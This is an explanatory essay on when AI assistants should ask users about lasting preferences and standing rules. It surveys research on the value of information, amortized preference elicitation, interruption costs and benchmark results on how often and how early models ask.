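# Whether AI assistants should ask users about long-term preferences and standing rules, and how often they do

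## What a standing-rule question is

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person, such as sorting a mailbox, booking a table or replying to invitations. Many people now use the same assistant for months, and some let it act while they are away. How well it serves them then depends partly on what it has learned about their preferences, many of which they leave unstated. An assistant can wait for an unstated preference to come up, or it can ask about it.

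*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATRBench, a test of whether assistants ask about a user's preferences before they need them, with the example of a user who dislikes crowded or loud events. Over several sessions, the assistant helps this user with ordinary errands, at least one of them related to going out. The user sees no reason to mention the dislike, and the assistant doesn't ask. Later, while the user is offline, an invitation to a crowded event arrives, and the assistant accepts because nothing in its records gives a reason to refuse. In a second version, the assistant asks during the earlier errand and later declines the invitation.

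The assistant in the first version handled the invitation competently. It lacked a fact that was not in the user's history, so a better memory would not have supplied it.

It lacked a standing rule, meaning a user's lasting preference or constraint that settles how the assistant should act whenever a certain kind of decision recurs. Wu and colleagues give the assistants they test a definition with four conditions: a standing rule is a long-term preference, fixes how to act on a recurring decision, holds across the user's future tasks, and is more than a detail of the task at hand. "Decline Saturday's street party" fails the last condition. "I'm an introvert" describes something lasting but doesn't settle the decision, since plenty of introverts would go to the party. "Decline invitations to crowded or loud events" meets all four conditions.

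Most standing rules are more mundane than that one. Wu and colleagues give examples such as answering "tentative" when an invitation clashes with something unresolved, choosing locally adapted native plants when shopping for the garden, and deleting promotional email outright. The email example shows when a rule is worth knowing. Assistants tend to archive such mail because that is the cautious option, so a user who wants it archived loses nothing if the assistant never learns the preference, while a user who wants it deleted has to correct the assistant every time. Wu and colleagues keep only rules that a helpful assistant would plausibly break if it didn't know them.

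### Three kinds of question

Assistants often ask users questions, but mostly for reasons other than learning a standing rule. Wu and colleagues describe a session that contains all three kinds of question relevant here. A user wants help replying to a message. The assistant finds the thread and asks what the reply should say. This is a clarifying question, which an assistant asks because the current task is ambiguous or lacks information. After drafting the reply, the assistant asks whether the user approves it, and sends it only after the user says yes. This is a permission request, which seeks approval for one particular action before the assistant takes it.

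After the message has been sent and the task is finished, the assistant asks whether it should always draft messages of this category first, so that the user can revise them before they go out. The user answers that editorial or culturally sensitive messages should always come as drafts. A standing-rule question is one whose answer is meant to govern later tasks, whether or not the current task needs it. This last question is an example, and its answer could affect only later tasks because the current one was already finished.

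The three answers apply for different lengths of time. The answer about what the reply should say matters only until the reply is written, and approval to send covers only that reply. The answer about drafts applies until the user changes it.

Software already supports the first two kinds of question. Anthropic, the company that develops the assistant Claude, tells developers who build applications on it that Claude requests input in two situations, when it needs permission (for instance, to delete files) and when it has a clarifying question (such as which database to use for a new project). In both cases, work pauses until Claude gets an answer. Anthropic describes no third situation for questions about later work, though Claude can still ask them in ordinary conversation. The omission is understandable because a missing approval or database choice can hold up the job, while a missing answer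 to a standing-rule question rarely does. An assistant can therefore skip standing-rule questions indefinitely and still finish its tasks without visible fault.

Wording often determines whether a question is a clarifying question or a standing-rule question. "Would you like an aisle seat?" concerns this flight, while "Do you generally want an aisle seat?" concerns all flights. To count standing-rule questions, Wu and colleagues needed a detailed definition. They include indirect forms such as "let me know if you'd like ...", provided these concern future or default behaviour. They exclude questions about choices in the current task, questions about the formatting of the current document, and requests to confirm a rule the user has already stated. They also exclude a bare announcement that the assistant will remember something, since it is not a question.

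### The mixed form

An assistant can also widen a question about the current task to cover later ones. If the user is present when it handles the crowded invitation, it might ask, "Shall I decline this one, and should I always decline events like it?" This counts as a standing-rule question under the definition above because the answer to its second half is meant to apply to later tasks.

Wu and colleagues address a narrower problem, asking for information that the current task does not need. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for the mixed form because it separates two choices. The first is whether to count only a question's benefits to the current task, or also its benefits to later tasks, when deciding if it is worth asking. The second is when to ask. An assistant may judge a question worthwhile because of its later uses and still wait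 to ask it until the first task where the subject comes up.

A permission request can widen in the same way, and this is a built-in feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's example prompt, which requests permission to run a project's tests, offers "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. The second choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, whereas an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow, so the user can see what the rule covers before agreeing to it.

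These saved permissions are standing rules, but limited ones. They define what the assistant may do without asking, but give it little information about what the user would like done. A user could give an assistant blanket permission to answer invitations and still hate that it accepted a particular one.

### How an answer reaches a later session

If a user tells a language model "I can't stand crowds," the model, as companies ordinarily deploy it, will not retain the remark next month, though a person probably would. Its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its only information about a particular user is the text that the surrounding software places in its input, called the context window. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, explains that details held only in that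 window typically do not persist when the user opens a new session.

The long-term memory that companies market is a store outside the model. The product saves chat logs, summaries or extracted details and later supplies them to the model, which is unchanged. Sampson and Bogen liken this store to a filing cabinet. Developers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, but they mostly do this to suit a field or a group of customers. Sampson and Bogen think fine-tuning a model on one person's account is conceivable but far from the usual practice.

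The software has to save the user's answer about crowded events, because a new session opens with an empty context. It then adds the saved note to that context, and the model reads the note along with the invitation. In their test, Wu and colleagues do this in the simplest way, by adding the transcript of each finished session to the instructions for the next one. Commercial products are more selective, and they carry rules forward in two main forms.

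The first form is text that the user writes. ChatGPT has a field for custom instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these apply to all chats, and the user can edit or delete them at any time. The field holds 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans. Programmers who use Claude Code keep a file of instructions for each project, and Claude reads it at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends the file for "always do X" rules and suggests adding to it when the user repeats a correction from the previous session.

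The other form is memory, which is information about the user that the product stores and the assistant carries from one conversation to later ones. A user can ask for something to be saved. If someone tells Claude Code to "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs for installing software packages), Claude saves that to its own notes. ChatGPT may also save details it treats as useful context without being asked, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can draw on past chats as well, so a dietary preference mentioned once can narrow a later search for restaurants.

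Neither form guarantees that the assistant will obey the rule. Anthropic describes both the instruction file and the notes as context that Claude reads and tries to follow, and if two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. By contrast, the Claude Code program itself enforces the saved permissions described earlier, regardless of the model's output. When a session begins, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever is shorter. OpenAI says ChatGPT selects which of the available information is relevant to a response. An answer the user gave months ago may therefore be missing from the model's context when it is needed.

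An assistant should presumably phrase a standing-rule question so that the answer is concrete enough to check. Anthropic gives users similar advice about writing instructions, recommending "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly". An answer like "decline anything with a big crowd unless my sister is going" is far more usable as a note than "I'm a bit careful about social stuff".

### Four ways to come to hold a rule

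Before software can carry a rule forward, the assistant has to get hold of it. There are four ways, and each has its advocates.

The assistant can ask ahead, before any task depends on the answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an assistant booking a hotel could ask which aeroplane seat the user prefers, even though the booking doesn't require it. Supporters of asking ahead value having the answer ready when a task needs it, since the user may be out of reach by then, and learning preferences that a search of the user's history would miss.

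Alternatively, the assistant can wait to ask until a task requires the answer. For example, it can ask about the seat when the flight comes up. People who favour this approach want the user to see immediately why the assistant is asking, and they object to taking up the user's time and requesting private information for tasks that may never arise. The crowded invitation is an awkward case for them because the user was offline when the assistant needed the answer. They could reply that the assistant should have left the invitation unanswered until the user came back, which is reasonable if the invitation can wait.

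A third option is to infer the rule. If the user has turned down three festivals and a street party, the assistant may not need to be told the rule. Supporters like that this spares the user a question, and they often trust what people do more than what people say about themselves.

The fourth way is for the user to state or write the rule unprompted. OpenAI recommends custom instructions for stable preferences and the chat itself for the current task. Supporters of this approach value control, since the user decides what the assistant should know and puts it in their own words.

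In practice the four overlap. An assistant that has noticed the refused festivals can ask whether to decline such events from now on, which combines an inference with a standing-rule question. The combination is less clear when a user answers a clarifying question about one flight ("aisle, please") and the memory software saves the answer as a general preference. The assistant then has a rule that the user never stated as one.

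People disagree about two questions. The first is whether assistants should ask users about standing rules and, if so, which rules they should ask about and when. The second is the factual question of how often assistants do ask.

Counting an assistant's clarifying questions could mislead in either direction about how often it asks standing-rule questions, although clarifying questions are easier to find. Claude, for instance, asks them through a dedicated tool, and a developer can log each use. An assistant that asks about dates, budget and departure airport for every trip would have a high count without holding any standing rules. Another might ask once whether the user always flies from the same airport and keeps hotels under the same nightly price, then store the answers. It would have less to clarify on later trips, so its standing-rule questions would lower its count. A log of the dedicated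 tool could also miss standing-rule questions altogether, since an assistant may ask them in an ordinary chat message after the work is done, as the one with the drafted reply did.

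## The case for asking before the answer is needed

An assistant can't remember a preference that never came up, as the crowded invitation showed. Wang and colleagues make the same point about software that infers a profile from past conversations, since it also needs evidence.

The gap matters most when the user is away. A user who is present can read a draft and correct a wrong guess, but when the user is offline, the assistant's first action takes effect before they can object. For this reason, Wu and colleagues score only the first relevant decision in each test session and give no credit for a later recovery. The user can withdraw from the crowded event the next morning with some embarrassment, but a deleted message or a non-refundable ticket may be harder to undo. An assistant could hold everything until the user returns, but that gives up much of the point of delegating.

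Supporters of asking ahead also prefer the user's own answer to a guess based on past behaviour. A user who turned down three festivals may dislike crowds, or may have been short of money that summer or had a bad back. The reason affects whether the user would want to go to a free street party next week, and the assistant can find it out with one question. The answer also leaves a record that the user can later recognise or dispute.

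All this explains why an early answer would be useful to an assistant, but it doesn't show that the answer is worth an interruption, and nobody proposes asking about everything. Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off as expected usefulness on later tasks minus the burden of the interaction. They say this is hard to judge because the current task doesn't reveal which unknown preference will matter, and the benefit comes later, if at all. Wang and colleagues give a more developed account of when a question is worth asking.

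### How small gains add up

The usual way to decide whether a question is worth asking considers only one task. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant first estimates how well its best available action would turn out, given its current beliefs about the user. It then works out the best action after each possible answer to a question and averages the expected results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is the expected improvement over the first estimate. The assistant asks if this value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts on its current beliefs.

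Wang and colleagues keep this accounting but change what goes on the benefit side. They measure how well a choice suits the user on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain from knowing a preference is the score of the assistant's choice with the preference in its profile, minus the score without it. The cost combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing something personal. They then define the Prospective Personalization Value (PPV) of a missing preference:

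PPV = (expected gains on all future tasks, added together) − (cost of asking once)

The sum starts with the next task, because improvements to the current one count as ordinary clarification. Tasks that the preference doesn't affect add zero, as when a user with a seat preference books a hotel. The user answers the question once and benefits whenever the preference is relevant.

Their Proposition 1 concerns an assistant that asks about a preference only when knowing it would improve the current task by more than the question costs. If the improvement is smaller than that cost at every task, given what the assistant has learned by then, the assistant will never ask, however many tasks follow. PPV, by contrast, is positive exactly when the summed gains exceed the cost. If every relevant task gains the same amount g and the question costs C, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of relevant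 tasks is greater than C/g.

Wang and colleagues rightly call this an elementary consequence of the definitions. It is still easy to overlook, because waiting seems only to postpone the question, when in these cases it means the question is never asked.

In their example, asking about a seat preference subtracts 0.15, and knowing it adds 0.05 to each flight booking. An assistant that judges each booking separately would skip the question during a hotel booking and again at every flight, because asking would lose 0.10 (0.05 − 0.15) each time. But the user only has to answer once, so asking loses 0.05 over two flights, breaks even at three and gains 0.05 at four. By the fortieth flight, the assistant would have forgone gains of 2.00 to avoid a single loss of 0.15.

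Wang and colleagues call such preferences amortization-dependent because no single use justifies acquiring them, but all the uses together do. In their simulated benchmark, these made up about a third of the preferences that were both feasible and worth acquiring over 20 tasks.

The condition "given whatever the assistant has learned by then" matters because the value of a question depends on what the assistant already knows. In one logged case, asking about a user's preferred cuisine carried a penalty of 0.075, and the expected gain was at first at most 0.070 on any one task. Once the assistant knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the expected gain rose to 0.095 on a dinner task, so an assistant counting only that task asked. Answers can also overlap. The assistant may learn most of what it would get from asking about seats from someone's cabin class, so the two gains can't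 simply be added.

### When the question finds nothing

The seat example assumes that there is a preference to find. Plenty of people don't care where they sit. Let h, the hit rate, be the chance that a question uncovers a real preference, and let the 0.05 be the gain per use when there is one. Wang and colleagues don't include this factor in their example; the arithmetic here is an extension of it. The expected net benefit after n uses becomes h × n × 0.05 − 0.15, and the number of uses needed to break even becomes

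cost / (h × gain per use)

If every question hits, three uses are needed, as before. If half do, six are needed. At h = 0.1, the number is 0.15 / 0.005, or 30 uses. Someone who flies four times a year would take seven and a half years to reach 30, while someone who receives five promotional emails a day would take six days. A hit rate of one in ten is not pessimistic, since Wu and colleagues found rates of about 6 to 10 per cent for most models that they instructed to ask in every session.

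The figure of 30 is sensitive to how much a miss burdens the user. "No, I don't mind" is a quick answer and discloses little. If the burden were 0.05 for a miss and 0.15 for a hit, the average at h = 0.1 would be 0.06 and the break-even point would fall to 12 uses. Multiplying the estimated gain by a hit rate may also discount it twice, because the method that Wang and colleagues use to estimate gains already averages over the possible answers, including those that leave the booking unchanged.

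In this formula, doubling the hit rate halves the number of times an assistant must use an answer for the question to be worth asking. An assistant that picks its questions well can therefore ask about less frequent decisions.

### Choosing whether to ask, defer or skip

Wang and colleagues turn PPV into a working procedure called Active Preference Acquisition. It runs once before the user's first task and again whenever a task arrives.

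A language model first chooses up to ten unknown preferences from a published list of attributes. Its instructions forbid it to guess their values or to propose anything the user has already stated or declined to answer. The model then estimates which kinds of task are likely to come up, such as flights, restaurant bookings or recurring meetings, without trying to predict particular events. A program converts these estimates into an expected number of tasks of each kind.

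To find out what knowing a preference is worth, the procedure takes three sample tasks of each kind and checks how many involve the preference. For those tasks, it fills in each possible answer, reruns the assistant's task-solving program, and measures how much the choice improves on average. It thus calculates whether a fact would change a choice instead of relying on a language model to judge which facts seem important. The benefit is the expected number of tasks multiplied by the share in which the preference matters and by the average improvement. The score is the benefit minus the costs.

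With the figures from the seat example, if ten tasks remain and four are forecast to be flights, the seat question scores 4 × 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the assistant can consider asking it. If only two are forecast to be flights, the question scores −0.05 and the assistant should wait. If the user then books a couple of conference hotels, the forecast number of flights may rise and the question may become worth asking.

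Each interaction has an allowance for questions, and each question uses some of it. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest positive score per unit of allowance used, asks the user about it, and rescores the rest based on the answer. It repeats this until no candidate that fits the remaining allowance has a positive score. "Defer" keeps a preference on the list for later, either because it doesn't yet look worth asking about or because another question has used up the allowance. "Skip" removes a preference from consideration. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the assistant asks about the seat, defers a dining preference because restaurant tasks are rare, defers the hotel budget because the seat question has used up the allowance, and skips a political preference that the user has previously refused to discuss.

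The budget keeps the assistant from asking too many questions at once, but it resets at every interaction. The assistant can therefore never ask a question that exceeds one interaction's allowance, even if the benefit of the answer would be many times greater than the burden of asking. Wang and colleagues suggest letting unused allowance accumulate. The procedure is also greedy, choosing the question that looks best at each step, and they offer no guarantee that it finds the best set of questions.

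### Where the accounting comes from

Decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of asking a question long before AI assistants existed. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), describes a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know what the work will cost it, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96.

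Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknown numbers. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid lets the company control whether it wins. These increases are also the most the company should pay any real, fallible source for the same information.

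This means that being unsure about a preference is a poor reason for an assistant to ask about it. An assistant may not know the user's favourite colour, but learning it would not change any booking. Howard also found that knowing both numbers was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. Evaluating questions one at a time can therefore underestimate their combined value.

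*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000) applies this kind of valuation to questions about a person's preferences. Its algorithm repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information for the decision and stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation falls below a set threshold.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, argued that choosing one question at a time in this way can produce very poor results. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is what the user wants. At each step, the system either asks a question, which burdens the user and may get a mistaken answer, or makes its decision and stops.

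His example has seven possible outcomes. Six form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones and dislikes the other four, but the system doesn't know which two. The seventh is a safe choice worth about 0.75 to the user. Each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes in the ring with equal chance. If one question reveals an outcome the user loves, the other loved outcome could still be on either side of it. The best risky decision is then worth 0.95 if the system picks the right side and 0.50 if it picks the wrong one, an average of about 0.73, so the system should still make the safe choice. Since no single answer can change the decision, a system that looks only one question ahead calculates that every question is worthless and asks none. A short series of questions would find the pair and raise the result to about 0.95.

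Boutilier considers several questions that inform one decision, whereas a standing rule is a single answer that applies to many. The mistake is similar because in both cases the benefit appears only in a total that the system never calculates. Boutilier remarks that his methods extend easily to a set of decisions, but he leaves long-term interaction, including changing preferences, as a challenge for later work. Wang and colleagues accept that the older theory can accommodate long-term benefits. Proposition 1 therefore counts against treating the current task as the whole problem, as Dong and colleagues do when they model a request, some questions and one final action, but not against value of information itself.

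### What the argument takes for granted

PPV depends on a forecast. If the expected flights never happen, the user has answered a question needlessly. This risk matters less the further the forecast is above the break-even point. An assistant that expects four flights and needs three to break even has little room for error, but one that expects 200 promotional emails could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be well above break-even. A simple forecast may be enough. Wang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from using their language model's predictions instead of treating all kinds of task as equally likely. They suggest that the regular design of their benchmark may have made equal weights a good approximation, and real users' tasks are probably less evenly distributed.

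The argument also depends on users giving correct answers. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, the simulated user always reports the true preference when asked. Boutilier, by contrast, notes that people find it very difficult to assess their own preferences numerically, and his examples give each answer a 3 per cent chance of being wrong. An error matters more in a stored rule than in a single decision because it is repeated each time the rule is used. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer loses as much per use as a right one gains. The average gain in the seat example then falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and breaking even takes five uses instead of three. A correct answer can also go out of date.

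The value of asking also depends on what the assistant would learn without asking. Wang and colleagues confine PPV to preferences that the assistant can't reliably infer from its history, but it may be able to infer them later as that history grows. If the user would correct the seat on the first two bookings and the assistant would learn from those corrections, asking prevents only those two mistakes. Preventing them is worth 0.10, which is too little to justify the question. The case for asking is stronger when users don't correct mistakes, as when a user accepts the middle seat without comment.

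The most questionable assumption is probably that effort, privacy and a better seat can be measured on one scale. Howard's company doesn't need this assumption because everything it weighs is money. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that averaging over a user's possible preferences requires assumptions about how to calibrate them, and suggests that uneasy readers think in monetary terms instead. Dong and colleagues stipulate the values in one of their tests, making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal. Wang and colleagues assign each question an asking cost, and count effort at half weight and disclosure risk at a quarter.

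These choices affect which questions are judged worth asking. If the penalty for asking the seat question is 0.30, the answer must be used six times to justify it, so the assistant should not ask a user who flies only four times. The penalty for a given question is also fixed, whereas a real user may find the tenth question of the week much more irritating than the first. The general claim is more robust than any particular score, because a steady gain will eventually outweigh a one-off penalty on any scale. But nobody can say that a particular question is worth asking without first deciding how much a minute of the user's attention is worth.

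### Reuse and timing

An assistant that counts later uses of an answer doesn't have to ask before the first of them. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate choices, writing that "asking early is a possible behaviour, not the claim."

Their own evidence gives little support for asking early. They compared their procedure with an oracle that had access to the user's hidden preferences and the upcoming tasks, and scheduled its questions to get the best possible result. The oracle acquired many of the amortization-dependent preferences, but none before the first task that used them. Ties went to the later date by design, so the result shows that asking earlier was never necessary for those preferences, not that it would have done harm. Asking early did occasionally help with other preferences when the budget was tight. In one case, questions about how far the user would travel to a restaurant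 and about spending on meals together exceeded the budget for one interaction, so the oracle asked about distance one task ahead.

Waiting has a clear advantage when the future is uncertain. In the seat preference example, suppose the user is equally likely to take no flights or four. Asking during the hotel booking subtracts 0.15 for certain and adds 0.10 on average, for an expected loss of 0.05. Waiting to ask until the first flight, with all four in view, changes nothing if the user never flies and gains 0.05 otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.025. An assistant can therefore count the full value of reusing an answer and still do better by waiting to ask.

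That calculation depends on the user being available when the first flight comes up. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the user can always answer when a task arrives, while Wu and colleagues take the user offline before the tasks that matter. The user's absence can make asking early worthwhile even if the answer is used only once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an invitation to a crowded event will arrive overnight and need a reply before morning, and that accepting it wrongly would mean a loss of 0.60 for the user. Asking the evening before avoids an average loss of 0.18, which outweighs the 0.15 lost by asking.

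## The case for asking only when the current task needs the answer

If a user asks an assistant to book a hotel and it asks which aeroplane seats they prefer, they have to stop and think about a flight they may never take. The question is certain to interrupt them, but it helps only if the assistant is right that the answer will be needed later. People who favour waiting accept that such questions sometimes help, but they argue that the assistant seldom knows enough to justify the interruption and will know more if it waits.

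Supporters of asking only when the current task needs the answer also expect better answers. A user asked in the abstract whether to decline crowded events may say yes while thinking of nightclubs. The same user will probably notice that family is an exception if the question comes up over an invitation to a cousin's wedding. This is plausible, though the situation at hand can also distort an answer. Someone who has just had a miserable evening at a street party may rule out more than they mean to.

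Waiting to ask also limits what the user discloses, because the assistant requests only what the current task needs. Dong and colleagues want assistants to collect as little personal data as possible and to leave users free to decline a question.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out when a program should interrupt someone to offer help. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated how likely they were to want their calendar or a new appointment. The classifier had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

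Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Each option has one value if the user wants it and another if they don't, on a scale from 0 to 1:

expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

Here is an example with invented values:

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
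| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.7p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5p |

In hindsight, asking is never the best choice. If the user wanted the appointment, the program should have made it, and if they didn't, it should have done nothing. But asking is never very bad, so it is the best choice when the program is unsure. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1.0 − 0.7p = 0.8 + 0.1p, or p = 0.25, and asking and acting are equally good at p = 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.75, and act above that. At p = 0.5, doing nothing scores 0.65, asking 0.85 and acting 0.75.

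The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might reduce the expected utility of asking by an extra 0.2 whatever they answer, to 0.6 + 0.1p. Either acting or doing nothing is then better than asking at every value of p, so the program should never ask. It should do nothing up to about p = 0.42 and act above that. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the probability needed for acting. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds, so someone who hated questions could have fewer of them.

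Horvitz also describes ways to avoid a question without making a blind guess. If LookOut couldn't find a day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. He calls this doing less, but doing it correctly. An assistant today could leave a draft refusal for the user to send. When LookOut did ask, the user could ignore the question, and the program would wait for a time that depended on p, make an apologetic gesture and disappear.

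Under this scheme, asking about aeroplane seats during a hotel booking scores lower than not asking, whatever p is, unless the designer includes later flights in the values, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Which questions a task can justify

Dong and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, using the value-of-information test from the previous section. The model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, proposes several questions with a fixed set of answers, predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates what the user wants given each answer. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, then repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

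A comparison by Dong and colleagues shows why the importance of the task matters as well as the assistant's uncertainty. They compared their method with one that stops asking once it is 90 per cent confident. In an animal-guessing game, their method stopped after eight questions because little was at stake. It was only 55 per cent confident, but its answer, an alpaca, was right. The 90 per cent rule would have continued to the seventeenth question. In a medical diagnosis worth ten times as much, the 90 per cent rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. Their method continued to the thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

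A few well-chosen questions can be enough. In another test, the assistant saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it scored 0.17 with no questions and 0.36 when it asked four every time. It also scored 0.36 with the value-of-information method, which asked about one and a half questions on average. In an online shopping test with a penalty of 0.05 per question, however, the assistant scored slightly higher by asking nothing (0.54) than by using the method (0.52).

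The method also lost to simpler rules when the penalty for asking was high. Dong and colleagues varied the penalty per question in the guessing and diagnosis games, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the method with the best of several simpler rules at each level. At a penalty of 0.05, the method beat the best rule by 1.36 points. At 0.10, it lost by 0.90, and at 0.20, it lost by 0.96 to an assistant that asked nothing. If its estimates are accurate, an assistant that asks only when it expects a net gain should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model was presumably overestimating how much its questions would help.

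That result supports waiting to ask. If a model can overestimate the value of questions about its current task, its estimates for tasks nobody has requested yet are probably even less reliable. A developer who accepts this would let an assistant ask about future tasks only when the estimated value of a question exceeds its burden on the user by a wide margin.

### What a question costs the user

Dong and colleagues chose the figures for the burden of asking in their tests and didn't measure that burden on people. In *LHAW*, a study of long tasks with missing instructions, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) name three drawbacks of asking that such a figure has to cover: the user has to switch attention from whatever they were doing, the work may stop until they reply, and too many questions make them lose confidence in the assistant. Pu and colleagues argue that questions are a small burden in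 a chat, where the user expects to go back and forth, and a large one when an assistant is supposed to carry out dozens or hundreds of steps with little supervision.

A clarifying question in the middle of a job has all three drawbacks. A standing-rule question after the job is finished delays nothing, so anyone who objects to it has to rely on the other two. Loss of trust may be the more serious of these, because the user can't see what the question is for. Someone who is asked about crowds, seats and email just after having a hotel booked may reasonably wonder why the assistant is collecting this information.

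*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) draws on two studies of interruptions that predate these assistants. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how the task turns out. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that interrupted people worked faster but felt more stress. People who hurry to make up for an interruption can therefore finish on time but more stressed, and a developer who looks only at completion times could miss the harm.

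Horvitz's team recorded how long several LookOut users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The longer the message, the longer they waited, but the increase levelled off for long messages. In the sample Horvitz plots from one user, the waits were all within about ten seconds. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

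This is good evidence for waiting a few seconds, but much weaker evidence for waiting weeks until a flight comes up. Horvitz recorded when people were ready for help and didn't test whether they answered questions more accurately at that point, so the claim that people give better answers when facing a real decision still rests on common sense. His data are also compatible with asking about standing rules at a quiet moment, such as the end of a task.

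### How early a task needs its answers

An assistant that asks only when a task needs the answer still has to decide when during the task to ask. Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested how much this timing matters, using 84 tasks from which Pu and colleagues had removed some information. Of these, 36 involved using software tools, 30 were office jobs in a simulated company, and 18 were repairs to real code.

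The missing information fell into four kinds that Pu and colleagues had defined. A goal is what the assistant should produce, such as a table in a particular file format. An input is where to find something, such as the right database. A constraint is a rule or limit on how to do the work, such as a budget. Context is background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

To isolate the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took away the models' means of asking and supplied the missing detail themselves in a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through, measured against the number of actions the model usually took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and without the detail at any point. Three models attempted all the tasks, and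 a fourth attempted only those with software tools, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

The clearest results come from the tool and code tasks. Each figure below is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
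| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through. One task asked for data suitable for spreadsheets without naming a format. The models assumed JSON, a format programmers use, but the user wanted CSV, a simple table. A correction at 10 per cent fixed this. At 50 per cent, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions and start again, and by 90 per cent, all three had finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs did less damage early on because models could partly make up for them. For example, a model that didn't know which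 database table held the customer records could search the tables for them.

Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures support this only in some cases. In the tool tasks, a very late answer about an input did worse than no answer (0.25 against 0.33), but in code repair, even the latest answers did better than none for every kind of information. The tool-task figures also come from small groups, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and five for context, which is too few to conclude much. In the office tasks, models succeeded so rarely, even with full instructions, that the timing of goal information made no clear difference.

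Among the four kinds, constraints are the closest to standing rules. For example, "Decline invitations to crowded events" limits how the assistant may do a job. In code repair, constraints became less useful the later they arrived, but never useless. The tool tasks don't show whether the timing of constraints matters, because models did equally badly with and without them. Gulati and colleagues recommend supplying constraints before work begins. An assistant can follow that advice by asking at the start of a task, but a rule it stored months earlier would also be available in time, without interrupting the user.

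Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask. Each model attempted 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked some information, which a simulated user could supply. The instructions warned that critical details might be missing and told the model to ask for them. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the tool tasks, information about the goal was most valuable in the first 10 per cent of the task. By that standard, both models that asked did so far too late, although still early enough for many inputs.

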